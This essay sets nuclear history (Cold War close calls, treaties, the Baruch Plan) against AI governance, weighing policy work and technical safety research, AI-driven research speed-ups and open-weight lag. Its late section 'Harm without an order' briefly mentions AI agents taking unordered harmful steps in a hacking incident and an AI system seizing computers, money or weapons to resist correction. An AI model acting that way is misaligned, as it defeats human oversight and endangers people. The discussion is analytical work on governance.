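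The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are taking apart weapons they had already retired. The number available to armed forces is about 9,745, and it rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Britain are all thought to be adding warheads, and Russia may be. *World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the same totals, but this is weak confirmation because the American researchers contribute to SIPRI's yearbook.

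### Three close calls

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. On several occasions one might have.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow that such charges were a signal to surface, but the message apparently never reached the submarine's officers. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced.

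Other Soviet submariners on the same mission doubted this story. Arkhipov himself placed the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing and shining searchlights, and Savitsky thought he was under attack. The accounts also conflict on whether the captain could have fired without an order from Moscow. Even in Orlov's version, the crew prepared the torpedo but didn't launch it. But in both versions, an exhausted captain who was out of contact with his government considered using a nuclear weapon because of a misunderstanding.

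On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had let data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. In a well-known story, President Carter's national security adviser was woken at three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The 1979 alarm happened in mid-morning Washington time, so the story may be about another false alarm, caused by a faulty computer chip in June 1980.

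On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't begin a war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars detected no missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

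Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Petrov's reputation as the man who saved the world is exaggerated, because Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from other sensors before launching anything. That is a fair point, and the same could be said of NORAD, where the cross-check worked as intended. Still, one could object that these checks had to work within minutes, when a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten. They might have gone worse during a crisis, when officers were already expecting an attack.

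Governments did make rules for such cases. In June 1963, after messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In 1971 they signed a treaty that required each to notify the other at once if its warning systems picked up unidentified objects that might lead to nuclear war. The rules came 18 and 26 years after the first bomb. They were sensible and inexpensive, but they didn't resolve either of the later false alarms. In both, people on one side worked out the mistake by themselves.

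### How much eighty years of survival can show

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent, the chance of eighty years without one is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it is about 92 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war would therefore be unsurprising in either case, although one risk is ten times the other. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put about 67 per cent on the lower one, so the record is only weak evidence that the risk was low.

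Survival so far is evidence against very high risks. At a risk of 5 per cent a year, the chance of lasting this long would have been less than 2 per cent, and at any constant risk above about 3.7 per cent a year, it would have been less than one in twenty. But survival can't rule out a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would be far too high for a civilisation that hopes to last for centuries. The evidence is also slightly biased, because a large enough war would leave few people to estimate the risk.

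The real risk has certainly varied. Kennedy is reported to have put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two, though nobody can check his estimate. If the chance was one in three, those two weeks carried as much risk as forty years at 1 per cent a year, or four hundred years at 0.1 per cent.

Close calls offer more data than the single fact of survival, but they are just as hard to turn into a probability. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and 60 incidents that might have led to one. If each incident had carried a 1 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through all 60 without war would have been about 55 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would have been about 94 per cent. The disputes over B-59 and Petrov are about how likely those incidents were to lead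 to war, and historians can't estimate that precisely enough to choose between these figures.

Many strategists would deny that luck had much to do with avoiding nuclear war. They argue that it hasn't happened because no leader could expect to gain from it. Once both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, starting a war meant losing one's own cities. Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away from war in 1962, and later leaders were generally careful to keep American and Soviet troops from fighting each other directly. On this view, deterrence kept the yearly risk low, and it is misleading to compound that risk over decades as though war broke out by chance.

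Deterrence is probably a large part of why nobody started a nuclear war on purpose. It explains much less about false alarms, when an officer may believe that the other side has already fired. Fear of retaliation gives people a reason to double-check, but they also have a reason to hurry, because they could lose their missiles on the ground. If deterrence kept the peace, that was due mostly to the weapons themselves, which the late rules were supposed to restrain. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial exception, since it helped keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation by limiting their defences.

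The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. But Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, told the agency's annual conference in September 2026 that a world with more nuclear-armed countries is not safer, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Nine nuclear states make 36 possible pairs of opponents, and twenty would make 190. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but every new state would need its own warning systems, safeguards against unauthorised use and officers as sceptical as Petrov. For these reasons, the rules against spread probably lowered the risk of nuclear war, though the years of peace can't show by how much.

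## 2015 to 2026: the lessons drawn for AI

The nuclear rules came late, probably slowed the spread of the bomb and did little about the first arsenals. People who study AI disagree about what to learn from this. Some infer that rivals can still agree on rules after a dangerous technology exists, provided they come to see a common interest. Others think the chance comes during a brief period after a shock, so someone has to have a plan ready. Still others think some safety work can't wait for laws. Which view is right matters to anyone choosing between work on AI policy and technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable.

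### From historical studies to an IAEA for AI

The early studies were about the 1940s. Grace (2015) studied Szilard, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan, and the philosopher Toby Ord examined the wartime bomb programmes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). These writers presumably chose that decade because powerful AI still seemed some way off, and they wanted to know how people had behaved when they foresaw a danger.

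In 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI, the comparison entered political debate. In May, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need a body like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. In June, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only governments could create one. CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, lists the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury among the idea's other supporters. Several nuclear specialists, including Ian Stewart and Matt Korda, advised the AI community against copying nuclear governance too closely.

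The specialists had reason to be cautious. People who propose an IAEA for AI usually have in mind today's agency, which is much stronger than the one that opened in 1957. A new AI agency might well start out like the early IAEA.

The idea has lasted anyway. In a 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, and he responded by calling for an international institution to govern AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounts this and objects that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Experts at a February 2026 meeting on AI and nuclear risk often compared AI to nuclear technology while stressing that the two differ fundamentally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial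 Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### What 43 works looked for

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, tried to sort out this literature. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English that used nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. She left out works that merely discussed the analogy, and works that wanted existing treaties to cover particular military uses of AI. The 43 that remained dealt with four problems:

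- How societies first respond to a transformative technology. These works mostly cover the years from the discovery of fission to the Baruch Plan.
- How countries should handle the security risks and the competition. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", for example, adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict exports of key inputs to countries that stayed out.
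- Which international institutions and agreements might work. The IAEA is a frequent model here, and also a frequent target.
- How a single country can make AI safe. Some writers look to nuclear licensing, and others to the reporting of accidents or to liability rules like those in the Price-Anderson Act.

Hatz notes that earlier comparisons of AI with nuclear technology tended to focus on the 1940s, while later ones more often focus on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reactor regulation. She suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history shifts before researchers can finish studying it.

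Her main argument is that an analogy can be useful even if the two things aren't much alike. People can use terms from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to say exactly how competition over AI differs. Nuclear failures are warnings. The old proposals for international control also make it easier to discuss ambitious ideas today, since serious officials once considered handing the most dangerous technology of their time to an international body.

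This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it doesn't show that late rules may work for AI. Researchers can check whether a concept borrowed from deterrence theory fits AI by looking at AI. But the claim that late rules may work for AI because they worked for the bomb is a prediction that depends on the two cases being alike in whatever made the rules work.

### Rules once rivals share an interest

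Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, drew the most direct lesson about late rules in a 2025 report. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw that each would gain if fewer countries had the bomb. The researchers conclude that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable situation would look like and why they should all hold back. They also warn that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

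Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a "tacit partnership" between Washington and Moscow, with serious negotiations starting in Geneva in 1965, twenty years after the first nuclear test but only three years after the Cuban missile crisis.

The Baruch Plan would have left neither the United States nor the Soviet Union with a bomb, while the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let both keep theirs. Röhrlich argues more generally that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. So the treaty may have succeeded because it required less of the superpowers, and it is weak evidence that a common interest leads rivals to restrain themselves. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most powerful systems away from everyone else while continuing to compete with each other.

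Mutual vulnerability may also do less to limit competition over AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which better AI stops being worth having.

If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, drafting a grand treaty now probably won't achieve much. Policy workers would do more good by helping rival governments discover an interest they already share, or by making an agreement safer for them to accept. Part of that work is technical. Better ways to check compliance might have eased the inspection problem of 1946, even if Stalin would still have refused. Hatz cites a related finding from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing complex safety technology took close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

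The lesson also applies only to agreements between rivals. Congress needed nobody's consent in Moscow to pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

### A short opening after a shock

Zaidi and Dafoe think two conditions made it possible for the American government to propose something as radical as the Baruch Plan. The bomb was spectacular enough to change what people considered realistic, and the war had left a sense that ordinary politics had failed. Newly famous scientists backed international control, and the United States was already helping to build new world institutions.

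Opinion changed quickly in these months. In July 1945 Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to become more liberal before the United States would cooperate on the bomb. By September, just before he retired, he was proposing to the Cabinet that the Soviets refrain from building one in return for a share in peaceful atomic energy and a promise that the West wouldn't use its own. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking out for officials who are about to leave, since they are freer to be idealistic. But news of the Canadian spy ring damaged support for international control in February 1946, a month before Acheson's consultants finished their plan. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer, the plan's main author, was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

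This seems to mean that people should write their plans before the shock. Zaidi and Dafoe add that technical experts should learn how politics works and find allies early, and that shaping political discussion may matter more than doing a little more research. Oppenheimer, for example, taught the people drafting the American plan, most of whom knew almost nothing about atomic energy, and then wrote much of the plan himself.

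The United States had a detailed plan and eminent scientists to support it within a year of Hiroshima, but it still got no agreement. A few months' head start might have helped win over American opinion, but probably not Stalin.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied how Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence decisions about the bomb. *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022), a review of that study, distinguishes two versions of its thesis. The weaker version is that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with well. The stronger is that nobody can reliably affect a decision without being the one who makes it. Langosco accepts the first and isn't fully convinced of the second, which seems about right. Even in Washington, the diplomat George Kennan thought the scientists politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". They did help to defeat the May-Johnson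 bill there, although they had no legislature to lobby in Moscow.

A shock also creates an opening for very bad ideas. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell, until then best known for pacifism, argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war before the Soviets got the bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed bombing Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Anyone preparing a sensible plan for the aftermath of an AI disaster should expect it to compete with much worse ones.

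For the person choosing a career, this makes policy work partly a gamble on timing, since most of its value might come in a few unpredictable months, or never. The odds look better for national laws than for treaties. A technical researcher could also stay in research and keep the option open by getting to know some officials and being ready to help. Being technically right would still matter, since Oppenheimer's plan relied partly on denatured fuel, which didn't work.

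### Work that cannot wait

Ord starts with some people's suggestion that developers make AI systems more powerful first and work out safety and control just before the systems reach human-level general intelligence. This requires the leading project to be far enough ahead to stop and do the safety work without losing its lead. Ord thinks Soviet espionage shows that the leading project probably wouldn't be that far ahead.

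The Manhattan Project was secret and its main laboratory was hidden in the desert, but by one Soviet estimate the Soviets still obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on it and its British counterpart. The British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible was completed in July 1941, and the Soviets had a summary about two months later. In March 1943 they learned that reactors make plutonium suitable for a bomb, some two years after American chemists had isolated it. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico. They even learned from an American deletion. The first edition of the Smyth report mentioned that reactors can poison themselves by producing a substance that absorbs neutrons. The army cut the sentence from the next edition, and the Soviets found the change by comparing the two line by line.

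Ord estimates from cases like these that key ideas in AI would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even from a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's. Rivals would be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time for safety work. Research on control, safety and ethics therefore has to proceed alongside research on making AI more capable. A breakthrough would also reveal the most valuable secret, that it is possible. The Soviet government greatly expanded its nuclear programme after Hiroshima, when it no longer had to worry that the money would be wasted.

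The main objection, in Ord's view, is that only the Soviets spied this well. They had invested heavily in networks abroad and could recruit idealistic young communists at places like Cambridge. He thinks this objection has some force but guesses that spying will remain effective, and notes that a belief in open technology might motivate leakers as communism motivated those recruits.

A more serious problem is that leaked ideas need not mean a short lead. The Soviets knew about the plutonium route in March 1943 but didn't test a bomb until August 1949, more than six years later, because they still had to find the uranium and build the reactors. Ord cites estimates that spying saved them one to two years, so the American lead of four years would have been five or six without it. Four years would be a lot of time for AI safety research. Ord's dates for the hydrogen bomb support his argument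 better, since they put the Soviet Union only a year behind, or three if we count to its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955. How long a lead in AI would last depends on how much of the work a thief could skip, and someone who copied a model's weights would skip more than the Soviets did.

Still, the objection weakens Ord's argument more than his conclusion. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and spent them mostly on making more, so a long lead doesn't mean that anyone will use it for safety. Some questions also have to be settled before the threshold, however long the lead. Ord discusses one of them, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's physicists calculated that it wouldn't, but if they had been wrong, later legislation such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could not have undone the damage.

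Of the three lessons, this one most clearly favours doing technical research now, but it doesn't imply that researchers should ignore policy. Ord says Roosevelt's government made a large mistake by telling its atomic scientists to stay out of policy, because much of the best early thinking about the weapons came from them.

### Arguing from one case

These lessons all come from one technology, developed once. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is close to a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the course of events. Ord adds that chance plays a large part in developing such a technology, so the same conditions might lead to a different outcome a second time.

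One success is weak evidence of how often late rules succeed. If someone starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, their best estimate after one success is two in three, but the range that contains the true rate with 95 per cent probability still runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. Counting each nuclear treaty separately wouldn't narrow that range much, because the same few governments made them during the Cold War.

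Zaidi and Dafoe respond by relying less on how the story ended and more on the many smaller events within it, such as how officials reacted to information. For example, secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from properly challenging Groves's estimate that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. This shows that secrecy can protect a bad forecast, but not how often it does. Even the small events are open to dispute. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt that the Soviets should be told about the bomb, while Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr only thought he had made an impression and that Roosevelt mainly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. The two accounts of that meeting support opposite conclusions about whether scientists can persuade presidents.

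There is slightly more evidence on Ord's subject, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb in some form. Researchers can compare these attempts to some extent to learn why projects succeed or fail. They have less to compare on espionage, where only the Soviets had great success.

Another remedy is to study other technologies. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, and suggested cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons as places to start. At RAND, Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He argues that the right model depends on what AI becomes. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something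 like the nuclear system might suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the history of genetic engineering is more relevant. Four cases are very few, and Vermeer selected them partly because influential people were already proposing them as models, but he does specify which facts about AI would make the nuclear case the wrong one to use.

### Policy work or technical research

If binding rules on AI arrive as late as the nuclear ones did, some policy work will miss the moment it was meant for. The history of reactors suggests that technical research is more than an alternative to policy work, because a regulator can only require what somebody has learned how to do or to test. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission power to license reactors in 1954, but in 1971 the commission still didn't know whether emergency cooling would work in a large one. Technical research done before a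 law exists could make a late law much more useful, and it might be the only protection until then.

Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger, because competitors respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. In a close race, a new safety method might mainly speed up deployment. Researchers would then need a law, or at least an agreement between the competitors, to preserve the benefit of their work.

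The late nuclear treaties succeeded mostly with countries that had not yet built a bomb. Policy work aimed at the second or tenth developer of a dangerous AI system could therefore help even if it produces a rule years after the first system appears. The first developer, however, may cross the threshold before any treaty exists. The work most likely to reach it in time is safety research that it can use while building the system, along with national law, which took one year in the American nuclear case, compared with twenty-five for an international treaty.

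## Whether AI would leave time for rules after the threshold

Governments could take twenty-five years over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because only a few countries managed to build a bomb in that time, and no bomb went off over a city unless someone ordered it. Step 4 of the argument, that rules on AI may still matter after transformative AI appears, assumes that people will again have the time and the power to make rules. The nuclear record can't establish that they will, because that depends on how AI develops.

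### A jump in 1945, a slope in AI

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, at the average rate of improvement since gunpowder, chemists would have needed about 7,000 more years to match the plutonium bomb's power per kilogram. Other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000 years.

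The jump was much less clear in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, AI Impacts puts TNT at about $10,400 a ton. Each additional early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is divided among the bombs made by 1946. These figures are rough, but they show that the size of the jump depends on the measure. Power per kilogram was the important measure in 1945 because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

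AI has no single measure like this. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 150, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that this is almost twice the rate of the previous two years. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

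So the line has become steeper, but it has no jump like the one in 1945, and no company is far ahead on it. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with one Anthropic model and close behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in AI Frontiers in June 2025. A country either has the bomb or doesn't, they argued, and even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat the country that has it. They see AI as more like the combustion engine, because its value depends on how well it performs. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

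A smooth rise can still have an abrupt result. Grace points out that people who liken AI to nuclear technology often have in mind the moment when a reactor's chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, rather than the power of the bomb. Suppose a reactor starts with 100,000 fissions and each causes 0.99 more on average. After a thousand rounds, there are only about four fissions per round. If the average is about 2 per cent higher, at 1.01, there are about 2 billion.

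*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, gives another example, from military planning. An attractive move may lead to a trap that shows only at the tenth step. A planner who can see nine steps ahead would fall into it, but seeing one step further would be enough to avoid it. An index that merges many tests could easily miss a change like that.

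### AI that speeds up AI research

The best candidate for a sharp change is AI that improves AI. Each improvement makes researchers faster, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. If researchers speed up by more than the remaining discoveries get harder, progress accelerates even without more people or chips; otherwise it slows down again.

Some evidence on this appeared in November 2026, after a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The team used results from unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and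 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. Investors might well welcome a report that the company's progress had doubled.

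If the doubling is real, the effect on the researchers themselves must be larger, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
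2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises only with the square root of the work, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the figure might be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

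That last step is the weakest, because one year at double speed is as consistent with a single increase to a new steady pace as with continuing acceleration. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects something closer to a single increase. He observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver only moderately faster. AI does the tasks people can specify, but the work between those tasks still depends on people and limits the overall pace. The late-2026 evidence makes a sharp change more plausible than it was when Horowitz and Kahn wrote, but it does not show that one has begun.

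### A threshold that people may not recognise

In 1949 American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, but some senior officials didn't believe the American nuclear monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that no comparable way to detect superintelligence will exist. Governments may not know when a rival has reached it, and people may accept only gradually that this has happened.

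Anthropic has already had this difficulty with a threshold it set itself. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks, based on METR's report, that it had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

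The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could sort countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before a certain date. If well-informed people with access to a company's records can't agree on whether it has crossed a capability threshold, diplomats would have much more trouble setting such a date in an AI treaty.

### Four years or four months

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted 1,505 days. One way to measure a lead in AI is by how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap for models released since May 2024. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. That gap is about a sixteenth as long as the American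 monopoly. Several major open-weight models were two to six months behind when they were released.

Other measures give similar or slightly longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of about four months, both on Epoch's index and on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a dangerous capability might well appear first.

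These figures count from the day a company released its model. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models in private for some time, which would make the full interval longer. A company could also withhold a dangerous model altogether, but rivals would still be working towards the same capability, and the first to publish it would end the interval for everyone.

All the international rules on nuclear weapons came after the American monopoly ended, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect when six countries already had the bomb. Six governments can negotiate with one another, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, the capability can pass within days to thousands of people whom no government can identify. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that almost nothing can then stop the spread, and that users can cheaply remove the model's built-in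 safeguards. Users would still need chips to run the model, but how far governments could control chips is a separate problem.

The lag matters most if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone design a virus, because the general public would have that capability only a few months after the first developer. If the danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else, a model that is four months behind might be fairly harmless, and fast followers might even reduce the risk.

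### The nuclear timetable, ten times faster

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. On that timeline, about 200 days would separate the discovery of fission from the first bomb test. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote of the real crisis that if they had had to decide within a day, the course they chose would have been "filled with far more risks".

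The same compression applied to the nuclear rules gives this timetable:

| Event | Time after the first test | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act signed | 1.0 years | 5 weeks |
| First Soviet test | 4.1 years | 5 months |
| IAEA Statute in force | 12.0 years | 14 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 17.3 years | 21 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 24.6 years | 2.5 years |
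| First inspection agreement under the treaty | 26.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Model Additional Protocol approved | 51.8 years | 5.2 years |

Two and a half years may be enough time to write a treaty. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban in less than two weeks, and the convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect six months after Chernobyl. Serious talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted about three years. Most of the twenty-five years passed before those talks began. In that time Stalin died, the superpowers frightened each other over Cuba, and Moscow came to see inspection as useful. Diplomats can work faster, but it is hard to see how anyone could speed up a change of mind like Moscow's.

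If everything sped up equally, the changes of mind would come sooner too, and history would follow the same course. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think people and their institutions would lag behind technology. They compare this to technology keeping its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the extreme case, where technology moves ten times faster and politics no faster, Congress would still need a year to pass the Atomic Energy Act. By then the technology would have reached late 1955, when both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The five years between review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would contain fifty years' worth of technological change.

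A tenfold speed-up across all technology is a bold forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on their estimate that the research work AI can do is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, the total will grow at close to the faster rate. They expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. METR estimates a twofold speed-up for Anthropic, and the estimate covers only AI. At that pace, the treaty's twenty-five years would shrink to a little over twelve.

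### Whether the advantage levels off

The superpowers could bargain partly because extra bombs added little once each side could retaliate after any attack. Klyman and Piliero, like Zaidi and Dafoe, think AI is different, with advantages that "don't plateau". If there is no level of AI capability at which each side feels safe enough, neither has an obvious point to stop.

The levelling-off was clearer in theory than in practice, since the superpowers' combined stockpile eventually exceeded 60,000 warheads. Still, it meant a country that fell behind for a few years had time to catch up. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI improves gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if it believes a rival might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, it has a reason to strike first, perhaps at data centers. A fast transition could therefore lead to war before anyone had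 negotiated anything.

AI might also undermine the nuclear balance, which depends heavily on submarines that an enemy can't find. Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030. The United States is building twelve new missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them first went to sea, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

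There are good reasons to doubt that AI would end nuclear deterrence. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers argue that a leader would have to risk everything on a first strike that nobody could test beforehand. AI can also help hide weapons, for instance by running decoys that sound like submarines. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that fast progress could leave countries vulnerable until they adapt. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that technology moved slowly enough during the Cold War for each side to protect its forces in time.

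### Harm without an order

A bomb in storage does nothing, and in the close calls of the Cold War a person still had to decide whether to fire. People like Arkhipov and Petrov had at least a few minutes to be sceptical. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can take harmful steps that nobody ordered. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Modern War Institute article argues that nuclear security mostly means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

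Reactors are a closer comparison than bombs here, since nobody intended the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Governments could spend decades correcting their safety rules because each accident, however bad, left them able to try again. It is far from certain that the first serious failure of a very capable AI system would leave them that chance.

The length of the interval therefore depends on the danger. If people misuse AI, governments may face a series of bad but survivable incidents, like the warning signs Robichaud hopes for. If an AI system itself took control of enough computers, money or weapons to resist correction, there might be no interval. That possibility is disputed, but the nuclear record is no reason to dismiss it, because nuclear weapons cannot themselves resist new rules.

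### The case for a slow transition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that there will be plenty of time to make rules. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. It argues that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work are separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. In a World Bank talk, Narayanan said the transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

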